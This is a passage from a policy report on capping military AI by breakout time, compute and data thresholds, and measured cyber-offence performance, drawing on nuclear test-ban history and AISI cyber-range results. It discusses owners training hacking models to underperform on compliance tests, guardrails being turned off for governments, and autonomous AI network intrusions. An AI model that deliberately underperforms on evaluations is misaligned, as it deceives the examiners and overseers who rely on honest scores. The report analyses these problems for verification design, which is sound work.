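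Computing time also falls as methods improve. If it falls to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the five years in the table become 20 months after one year of research. A treaty can't reverse these improvements, just as it can't erase the experience Iranian engineers gained.

### When the model already exists

An existing AI model corresponds to the stock of enriched uranium. On 10,000 chips, the general model behind the hypothetical cyber agent (5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) would take 145 days to train, and the agent's further training (3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP) would take about two hours, so nearly all the work is done once the general model exists.

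The Iran deal could cap Iran's uranium stock because uranium is a physical material. Iran shipped out 25,000 pounds of it (more than 11 tonnes) before the deal took effect. A state that hands over a model's weights can keep a copy, and inspectors could never be sure it hadn't. The IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium when it lost access, but inspectors would struggle to establish a reliable inventory of weights even with full access.

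Some caps would forbid only deployment. A state might agree that its loitering munitions will not attack without human approval, but legally keep a finished model that can attack without it. The computing step would then take no time. In the table below, the computing times follow from the speed assumed above, and the fielding time for the munitions is the ten days for new circuit boards. The other times are invented. The submarine network trains on 16 chips and the cyber agent on 10,000.

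| Step | 2,000 munitions, model finished | Submarine-detection network, from nothing | Cyber agent, from an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | None | 54 days | 2 hours |
| Data gathering | None | 23 months | 14 days |
| Testing | 14 days | 6 months | 5 days |
| Fielding | 10 days | 12 months | 1 day |
| Total | 24 days | About 43 months | About 20 days |

Computing isn't the slowest step in any of the three. For the submarine network, the slowest step is collecting data. Suppose the model needs 500 recordings of foreign submarines and the sensors pick up five a week. The navy will wait nearly two years however many chips it buys, unless simulated recordings turn out to be good enough. It also has to lay the sensors before it can record anything, so those two steps can't overlap.

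Fielding may be the slow step for munitions if the change needs new boards or retrained crews as well as new software. The cyber agent doesn't have to wait for airframes or sensors, so its fielding time could easily be minutes instead of a day.

These totals assume that the state does nothing in advance, but it has every reason to prepare. If the treaty lets the army test its autonomous model in simulation, breakout with the munitions takes ten days instead of 24. A navy that already has seabed sensors and a library of recordings, both for permitted purposes, needs only to train and test, which takes about eight months instead of 43. What a state could do at short notice while still obeying the cap is its *latent capability*, and a declaration of its present forces might show none of it.

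A cap on the last step alone therefore leaves the shortest breakout time. To lengthen it, negotiators would have to restrict an earlier step that takes longer, as the Iran deal restricted centrifuges instead of relying on Iran's promise not to build a bomb. They might require munitions to have airframes with no room for a seeker, or limit the sensors used for submarine detection. Such rules have greater drawbacks because they also prohibit harmless or defensive uses of the same equipment. An army that accepts airframes with no room for a seeker, for example, gives up munitions that could find a moving target, even if an officer would have approved every shot.

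### Warning and response

Whether a breakout time is long enough depends on how quickly others can notice and act. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said the one-year goal for Iran was meant to leave time for an international response. Heinonen divides the year into detection time and action time. He thought that if Iran cheated openly, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks and its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran hid the work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months and a second round another month. That would leave about nine months of a one-year breakout time, but only about four of the seven or eight months he thought more realistic.

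Recent experience suggests that the formal response can be much slower. The IAEA lost access to Iran's main sites in June 2025, and its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council 15 months later, in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The case is unusual because Israel and the United States had already bombed the sites, and Iran gave the attacks as a reason to keep inspectors out. But if a treaty relied on a similar board to deal with a 24-day breakout, a referral at that pace would come more than a year too late.

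Inspectors would also have little time to detect a breakout. Suppose they visit the 2,000 munitions every 30 days. An owner who needs 24 days and starts work the day they leave will finish six days before they return. If the visits are unpredictable but still average one every 30 days, the chance that at least one falls within those 24 days is about 55 per cent. For the ten-day version, it is about 28 per cent. For the cyber agent, most of the 20 days' work happens on ordinary computers, where inspectors would have nothing to see. For large training runs, Daley proposes continuous monitoring during the run, with a rapid procedure for challenges and penalties agreed in advance. This could work for a data centre, but it wouldn't cover a laptop running tests or a workshop full of drones.

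The response to a breakout would also differ from the Iranian case. The states that confronted Iran were much stronger and could choose between sanctions and force. When two powers are equal, the most likely response to a breakout by one is a breakout by the other. Daley allows for this when he includes the cost of emergency counter-mobilisation among the reasons to want warning. The cheating side's lead would equal the time its rival took to detect the breakout, however long the breakout takes. If each side needs 24 days and one learns on day ten that the other has started, it will finish ten days behind.

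A ten-day lead might not decide much in autonomous munitions, but it could in cyber-offence if the attacker used it to disable the systems the other side needed to catch up. Short breakout times on both sides also make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that waits for proof of cheating may lose days it needs to respond, and will be tempted to start its own breakout because of a rumour. A longer breakout time would give both governments more time to check the rumour, though it wouldn't reduce the lead of a government that did cheat.

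## Compute and data thresholds set for one domain

How fast a state can break out of a cap depends partly on how much computation and data its system still needs. Most limits on these inputs apply to AI in general, but a US executive order of October 2023 set a separate threshold for biology. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning the order of the units in DNA or proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

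### A lower figure for biology

Both figures were thresholds for reporting, not caps. A company could train a model of any size if it told the government about its training plans, its security and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace these provisional figures with detailed technical conditions and keep those up to date.

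The order doesn't explain why the biology threshold is a thousand times lower, but the size of biology models suggests a reason. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by a research group that tracks AI models, found that leading biology models had used 10<sup>22</sup> operations or more. The largest, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had used about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The general threshold was more than 160 times higher, so none of them would have reached it. Yet some of these models could be dangerous. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people could exploit biological design tools to create new pathogens or evade screening.

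More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the biology threshold, but xTrimoPGLM-100B was six times over it. Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese company, developed that model, and an American reporting rule could hardly reach them. Later models used more compute. Biohub's *ESM3* reports that the protein model of that name took more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Evo 2, a DNA model, has 40 billion parameters, and Stanford University (2025) puts its training data at almost 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per nucleotide, its training took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is twenty times the biology threshold and a fiftieth of the general one.

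The order also required these reports only from "companies". Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biology models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a later survey of 1,196 models. Read literally, the order would have exempted most developers of these models from reporting, however much computation they used.

### What "primarily" left open

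The order didn't define "primarily". It could mean most of the training examples, most of the tokens (the small units of data a model reads) or most of the computation. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Its data included large protein and gene databases but was mostly text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply.

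The same gap exists at a larger scale. A model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP typically uses about ten trillion tokens of training data. Public databases hold roughly seven billion protein sequences. At 300 units per sequence and one token per unit, they come to about two trillion tokens, a fifth of that training data. A developer could therefore train on every known protein without falling under the biology rule.

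Deliberate dilution would also take little compute. A developer that wants to spend 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on protein data could spend slightly more than that on ordinary text in the same run, and the data would no longer be primarily biological. The total, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would still be a hundred times below the general threshold.

The order set no such lower threshold for hacking. It told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report when a foreign customer trained a model that could help with malicious cyber activity, but the interim test for such a model was again 10<sup>26</sup> operations, on a very large cluster. The general model behind the hypothetical cyber agent took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, so companies would not have had to report it.

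The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets one compute threshold for all general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Unless the developer rebuts that presumption, it must test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a navy's submarine-detection network of any size. It is therefore a precedent for using training compute as the unit of measurement, but not for a military cap.

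### How a fixed threshold erodes

How well a compute threshold works depends on the link between computation and capability, which better algorithms weaken. The table applies the threefold yearly fall in needed computation that Scher and colleagues cite to a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The last column uses the same H100 speed as the earlier estimates of breakout time.

| Years after the rule takes effect | Starting-year computation that a 10<sup>23</sup> run can match | Threshold needed to stop the original capability | Time for one H100 to reach that threshold |
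|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 years |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 11 months |
| 4 | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 36 days |
| 6 | 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 4 days |

After a little over six years, a run at the biology threshold could match what took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the start, making up for the thousandfold gap between the two American figures. If the computation needed halved only once a year, this would take ten years.

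Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, but then they have to watch for much smaller runs, which by year six would take four days on a single chip.

The factor of three comes from general-purpose AI and may be wrong for biology, where the link to computation looks weaker. Epoch AI thinks the availability and quality of data hold back biology models more than computation does. Its first survey found that training computation had grown by an average factor of eight to ten a year over six years. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) found that most of the rise came between 2017 and 2021 and that growth then slowed. If developers now improve their models mainly with better data, a compute threshold will miss the improvement.

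### Models too small to catch

A more basic objection is that the narrow models that matter most may fall below any workable threshold, even on the day it takes effect. Epoch AI reports that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training computation as the top specialised models, which predict one property such as a protein's shape. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, warned in comments on the executive order that design tools such as ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion could make biological weapons more harmful, and that large foundation models were not the only source of danger.

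A treaty could set its threshold at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to catch the hypothetical drone vision model, but one H100 reaches that in three days. A country with a million such chips could do about 126 million runs of that size a year. If it spent only 1 per cent of its chip time on them, inspectors would still face more than a million runs a year, nearly all of them for things like sorting parcels or reading X-rays. A threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would make the inspectors' work manageable, but it would miss the drone model, which uses a thousandth of that compute.

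Some narrow systems are easier for a compute threshold to cover because developers build them from larger models. Developers fine-tuned 253 of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey from existing models, including 58 from the ESM-2 family of protein models. A rule that counts the original model's computation, as Aguirre's would, could cover these systems. It wouldn't help with a model that a state trains from scratch on its own recordings.

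The objection also assumes that a small model could be militarily decisive, which nobody has demonstrated. But the arithmetic does show that a compute threshold is the wrong way to cap such a model, if one exists.

### Limits at other stages of a system's life

A treaty could also intervene at points other than training. The arms control researcher Thomas Reinhold approaches AI through the life cycle of a system. In a simplified life cycle for the submarine-detection network, the navy records sounds at sea, trains a model on them, tests it, puts it into service and later updates it. A treaty could limit where the navy records, how much computation it uses for training, what score the network reaches in trials or how many sensors the network runs.

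Updates need a separate rule. The network keeps recording while in service, and the navy can retrain the model on the new recordings. A limit that applied only before deployment would not cover that retraining.

Data come first in this cycle, and biologists have gone furthest in proposing limits on them. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) recommended oversight of biology models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and of models trained with less if they used especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible. The second condition avoids the argument over "primarily", since a small amount of sensitive data would be enough to bring a model under oversight.

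*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes grading the data itself on a scale of five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter controls at each level. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on variants of likely pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms. For the highest levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", where they send their code to the data and take away only checked results. The operator would also stop them from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Governments would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

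The proposal covers only new data, before they become generally available, which is sensible because nobody can recall the billions of sequences already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that the scale rests on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to a task in order to do it. Some models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels protect. If models generalise well enough from ordinary data, the levels will need revision.

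*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a tiered system for American federal data. A single framework would protect the data and also help American developers, because agencies' incompatible rules make the data hard to combine. A limit on military data would not have this commercial appeal.

### What happens when developers leave data out

Some developers have already excluded hazardous data. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that the company removed virus data, and some proteins from organisms on an American list of dangerous agents, before training the open version of ESM3. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals. Such exclusions are rare. Epoch AI found documented safeguards of any kind in only 3.2 per cent of the models it surveyed.

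*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the effect. Maiwald and co-author Crook also worked on the data-level proposal. The researchers trained versions of ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, where a score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

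| Gain in score from the smallest model to the largest | Trained on everything | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Exclusion therefore removed almost two-thirds of what the larger model would have gained on viruses and had almost no effect elsewhere. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. On this test, the loss was statistically clear only in the two largest model sizes, because small models were poor at the task anyway. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text on dual-use biology had a similarly selective effect on language models, whose general abilities did not suffer.

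These exclusions do not reliably last once a developer releases a model's weights. Someone with the missing data and modest resources can restore much of the excluded capability, though this usually takes more effort than removing safeguards added after training.

A company can leave data out of training to keep a capability from outsiders, who may not have that data. Leaving data out is a weaker safeguard in a treaty between states, because a state under a cap has the model, the data and the engineers. It could train a compliant model for the inspectors and train it on the excluded data later. Excluding data helps to stop capabilities from spreading, but a cap on a major power would have to limit what data the state gathers or holds.

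### Sonar recordings, battlefield images and software flaws

Export controls come close to limiting data for military AI. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examines when these controls apply. It also notes that states and arms makers increasingly want civilian data for military systems. Export controls restrict who may receive data, so they can slow a buyer but don't limit the data a state collects itself. The extension of the biology rules to military data described below is hypothetical.

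| Data | Scarcity | Holders | Can simulation replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar recordings of foreign submarines | High | Navies and close allies | Partly |
| Labelled battlefield images | High in peacetime, low in a long war | Armies, drone makers, satellite companies | Largely, for known equipment |
| Software vulnerability data | Low for published flaws, high for secret ones | Public catalogues, software companies, intelligence agencies | Largely |

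Sonar recordings are the best candidate for a data limit. A navy can model how sound travels through water at different depths and temperatures, and it can record its own submarines. But it can't accurately simulate a rival's submarine without knowing how that submarine sounds. A rule modelled on the American order would still fail, because submarines are a tiny part of what a sensor records. If a navy has 500 hours of submarine recordings and 100,000 hours of waves, whales and cargo ships, its training data are not "primarily" submarine recordings. The rule would have to count the hours of submarine recordings, regardless of what else was in the training data.

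No inspector could confirm that count, since a navy can copy and hide files as easily as model weights. Limiting data collection would be more practical. Two states might agree to keep sensors and survey ships out of the waters where each other's missile submarines patrol. Unlike a compute threshold, which loosens over time, such a limit could become more restrictive, because new classes of submarine sound different and old recordings lose value. But the states would have to name the patrol areas, or areas large enough to hide them, and seabed sensors are hard to find. Each navy would also keep whatever it had recorded before the treaty.

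**Battlefield images** are harder to limit. Raw pictures are plentiful in any war that uses drones, and an army at peace can buy satellite images or photograph equipment on exercises. Labelling them takes too little work to stop a state. At 30 seconds per image, marking the vehicles in a million images takes about 8,300 hours, or five people working for a year. Engineers can also use computer models of known tanks to generate labelled images showing them in any weather. Real images remain better for new camouflage and decoys, which gives an army at war an advantage. A data limit could reduce that advantage only by requiring the army to discard pictures of its enemy, which no army would agree to while fighting.

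**Vulnerability data** are the least suitable of the three. Public catalogues describe known flaws, and open-source projects publish both the faulty code and the repair. Intelligence agencies hold secret flaws, which are scarce and valuable, but a hacking model can be trained without them. It can attack a copy of real software on a private computer and get the result at once, so every attempt produces a labelled example and requires only computation. Defenders need the same data to find and repair flaws, so a limit would slow repairs more than it would hold back a state that can generate its own data.

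## Capping cyber-offence by measured performance

Neither counting weapons nor limiting computation and data works well for hacking tools, so a treaty might instead set a performance cap, meaning a maximum score on an agreed test. The closest precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited the explosive force of their underground nuclear tests. Applying that approach to cyber-offence is hypothetical.

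### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary insisted on at least that much. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the United States most likely chose 150 because it would interfere least with American weapons development and would stop the Soviet Union from running larger tests than Nevada could safely host.

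The limit did not apply until spring 1976. In the meantime, the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the permitted yield and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. A cyber cap announced two years ahead would encourage a similar rush.

Two further provisions from nuclear test agreements would be useful in a cyber treaty. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for individual "peaceful" explosions, such as those to dig canals, so that neither side could disguise a weapons test as engineering. A "whoops" clause also allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly.

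### How measurement error led to accusations

Neither side could hide an explosion near the limit, but estimating its size was difficult. Analysts averaged the strength of the ground waves that many stations recorded, then converted this magnitude into a yield:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local geology

The United States had derived A and B from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. The United States had known since 1965 that this effect could be large, because the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton device it exploded under an Alaskan island.

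Officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two. If a test's true yield was 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted this uncertainty because they reasoned that a single illegal test might escape notice but would bring little advantage, and that they would detect a long series.

In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. Its scientific panel conceded the following year that the estimates needed a geological correction, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet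 Nuclear Tests*, blamed the charges on a failure to allow for geology. With the best available correction, estimates for a few Soviet tests were still above the limit, but no more than random error would produce if every test was legal. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit.

Officials also misrepresented the uncertainty. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might be 300, as if the Soviet Union could use the whole range to cheat. But a state that cheats can't choose the direction of the error. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kilotons or below, and it was just as likely to be estimated above 600.

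Combining independent methods reduces random error. If each method is uncertain by a factor of two, two together are uncertain by a factor of 1.6, and three by 1.5. Combining methods doesn't correct for geology, because that correction requires data from explosions of known size at the same site. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. The Senate then failed to ratify the treaty, partly because senators doubted the measurements, so the two sides went without the data that could have improved those measurements.

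The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3, but misjudging the distance to the bomb by one metre could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

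In August and September 1988 the two countries both took measurements at two joint experiments, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. CORRTEX reportedly measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured it at 140 kilotons, which was within the legal limit. Washington had called this kind of seismic evidence inadequate.

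The two governments agreed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes this to the success of the joint experiments. Van der Vink and Paine give a more political account, in which the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing and CORRTEX suited them because it can't detect secret explosions and so couldn't help verify a complete ban. The experiments gave both sides a procedure they could accept, but most of the delay came from American disagreement about whether to limit testing at all. A government that dislikes a cyber cap could similarly use ambiguous scores to resist it.

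### How evaluators measure AI hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model averaged 16.

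In May a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That version also completed Cooling Tower, a previously unsolved range, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI also estimates the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it is unclear by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If the length kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold during two years of treaty negotiations.

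AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

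The result has limits because the network had automated protection but no security team, some Windows defences were off, and a router error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any well-defended organisation. But the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British business networks by themselves.

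OpenAI's threshold is broader than a score on one range. In September 2026 the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) describes this level as the ability to independently devise and carry out new attacks on protected targets, and says AISI's findings support the rating for both Astra models. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A company can therefore cross its own threshold and continue under tighter precautions, whereas a treaty cap would forbid the system.

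All these models are general-purpose, so a limit on general AI might already cover some of them, and their scores are weaker evidence about narrow hacking programs. But under a performance cap, inspectors don't have to decide whether a system is narrow or general, because the same test applies to both.

### What a score depends on

A treaty would have to specify the test conditions, because an AI system's score varies with them. This differs from a nuclear explosion, which has one yield even if analysts estimate it badly.

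| Condition | Effect on the score | What a treaty would have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Models keep improving up to 100 million tokens (small units of text) and probably beyond | Tokens allowed per run |
| Tools | Better supporting software raises success rates | A standard toolkit, or the owner's own |
| Safeguards | Refusals lower the score without removing the skill | Safeguards off |
| Starting point | Access inside the network removes the hardest steps | Outside, inside or both |
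| Version | A later version of Mythos Preview doubled its completions | A new test after each major update |

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating task length, so that it can compare models over time. It says that without this limit, success rates are too high to calculate a task length. A state at war would not keep to such a limit and would spend whatever an operation was worth. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, argues that testing a model alone understates the risk, which also depends on the model's tools and autonomy. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in cyber-offence, but AISI also says that better supporting software would raise the scores in its tests. A state could therefore pass a test with a plain model and add better tools soon afterwards.

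A harder problem is that owners have an incentive to make their models underperform. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's caution that its results show the models' minimum capabilities. Enforcing a cap requires evidence of their maximum capabilities. Test scores can prove a violation but not compliance, because the owner may have trained the model to fail or submitted an old version.

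The incentives under the test ban were better for verification. A state had to set off a real explosion to learn whether its bomb worked, and no credible method could muffle one near 150 kilotons. The owner of a hacking agent can test it at full strength in private and show examiners weaker performance. Examiners could counter this by taking the model's weights, adding their own tools and training it further until it stopped improving, but that would give a rival a copy of the weapon.

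### A cap of 30 per cent

Suppose two states agree that military systems must not be able to finish The Last Ones in more than 30 per cent of runs. Each run allows the system 100 million tokens and a standard toolkit, with its safeguards off. Assume for now that every system performs as well as it can. The table shows how imprecisely ten or so runs measure a system's true success rate. The ranges are exact 95 per cent confidence intervals and assume that runs are independent.

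| System and range | Runs completed | True rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| Mythos Preview, May, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100 per cent |

The April version of Mythos Preview would pass with 3 of 10, although its true rate could be twice the limit. The May version scored double the limit, but its true rate could be just under 30 per cent. The examiners therefore need a rule for deciding when a score counts as a violation, and any rule they choose will have drawbacks.

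| Rule for finding a violation | System at exactly 30 per cent fails | System at 50 per cent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more successes in 10 runs | 35 per cent of the time | 17 per cent |
| 6 or more successes in 10 runs | 5 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 39 or more successes in 100 runs | 3 per cent | 1 per cent |

Under the strictest rule, a system at the legal limit and tested every year would have a 73 per cent chance of failing at least once in three years. This would repeat the false accusations of the 1980s. A cautious state could avoid most false accusations by keeping its system at 10 per cent, where it would fail about once in 80 tests. Negotiators could also copy the "whoops" clause and require a second test before anyone alleges a violation.

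More runs are a better solution, and they are affordable. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 runs would total about $17,000. Nuclear powers could not repeat a test explosion that many times to settle a dispute about one bomb. But extra runs reduce only random error. The router fault in Zero Energy affected every run, much as Nevada's geology affected every estimate, so repeating the test wouldn't have corrected it. To correct errors of this kind, examiners would have to calibrate the range, for instance by having human experts and a jointly chosen public model attack it first.

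A 30 per cent cap would also allow a lot of damage. An attacker with a 30 per cent success rate has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a failed one may alert the defenders, but an attacker can also spread them over many targets. The true success rate would have to be about 1 per cent to keep the chance of any success in ten attempts below 10 per cent. Examiners would need to see about 300 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low. Those tests would cost only about $50,000, but a system built to underperform would also fail all of them.

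Choosing the level of the cap is also politically difficult. The superpowers agreed on 150 kilotons because they had to give up little. By December 2026, a cap based on The Last Ones would probably have required states to give up systems that companies were already selling. A cap that required them to give up nothing would have to be above Zero Energy, and AISI had no harder range to measure it with.

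### Defence, secrecy and open models

Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, and AISI calls AI cyber capabilities dual use. Defenders report large gains in finding flaws with recent models. The NCSC wants organisations to patch exposed systems within hours, which will be harder if a treaty limits the tools that find the flaws. One option is to leave flaw-finding uncapped and limit only complete attacks, since defenders have to find and repair flaws but rarely have to move through a whole network undetected and seize control.

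This reply works for routine patching, but less well for security teams that stage full attacks on their own employer's network to test its defences. Exempting these teams would create the same kind of loophole that the treaty on peaceful explosions closed, since a state could build a forbidden agent and call it a training aid. Without an exemption, defenders would prepare against weaker attackers than the criminals and non-members they face. States could instead permit strong agents only on networks whose owners consent, but that is a functional cap and needs no performance score. A ban on AI-initiated attacks against nuclear command systems is also a functional cap that needs no score.

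A second objection is that no state will submit its classified hacking systems for testing. The test ban gives some reason to think a state might, because the Soviet Union let Americans place a cable ten metres from a live nuclear weapon. The cable measured the explosion without showing how the bomb worked. Examiners could bring a sealed range to a military site, let the owner run its agent there and take away only the number of completed runs. The two sides would first have to agree on how to inspect a classified site.

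Even so, the examiners could not know whether the state had other, stronger agents. Under the test ban, other countries could detect any explosion near the limit, so states didn't have to present their bombs. A hacking agent stored unused on a classified server produces no signal to detect. Tests of public models are a partial substitute. If a Chinese or American company sells a model that finishes Zero Energy every time, its government can hardly claim that its own agents can't. Such tests would set a lower bound on each state's capability, but could not show that the state was under a cap.

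Another objection is that states and criminals could evade the cap by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cites AISI reporting that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months. He expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. A state could then keep its official agents under the cap and download a stronger model when it needed one.

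A performance cap would therefore make little sense without restrictions on releasing or training such models. A limit on general AI could provide these restrictions, which is an argument for negotiating the cap and the limit together. The MIRI draft would restrict new training but leave existing models in use. If the leading models stopped improving, open developers would also have less to copy, so their progress might slow.

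States could also let the cap rise with open-weight models, with a treaty that forbids military systems from scoring more than a fixed margin above the best open-weight model on the same range. This would limit a state's lead over others instead of its absolute capability, and a rival who fears dominance cares most about the lead. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, if open-weight models lag the leading models by four to six months, the leading models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as the open-weight models can. But the sliding cap would not make hacking less dangerous overall, and it would still depend on honest scores.

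### Developers' limits on access

Companies already restrict the use of strong hacking models. Quinn, a reporter for the news site Digit, writes that Anthropic suggested Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the company announced the model alongside Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity testing alliance with other AI developers and companies. The public versions of OpenAI's Astra models have guardrails against cyberattacks. These measures amount to a functional cap on customers, because they restrict what people may do with a model but leave its underlying skill intact.

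Developers' guardrails don't bind states. A developer can switch them off for a government, as OpenAI did when AISI, part of the British government, tested the Astra models. The tests were for safety research, but a military customer could receive the same version under a contract, and rivals would have no right to know. A state can also build its own model, steal a company's weights or wait for an open-weight equivalent. Booz Allen reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous hacking systems against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026.

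The companies' home governments also have little reason to make these limits a treaty obligation while they hope to stay ahead. Booz Allen urges the United States to "create and sustain cyber overmatch". A government that took this advice would want strict limits on public access but none on its own agents.

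## Limiting autonomous targeting by function and by number

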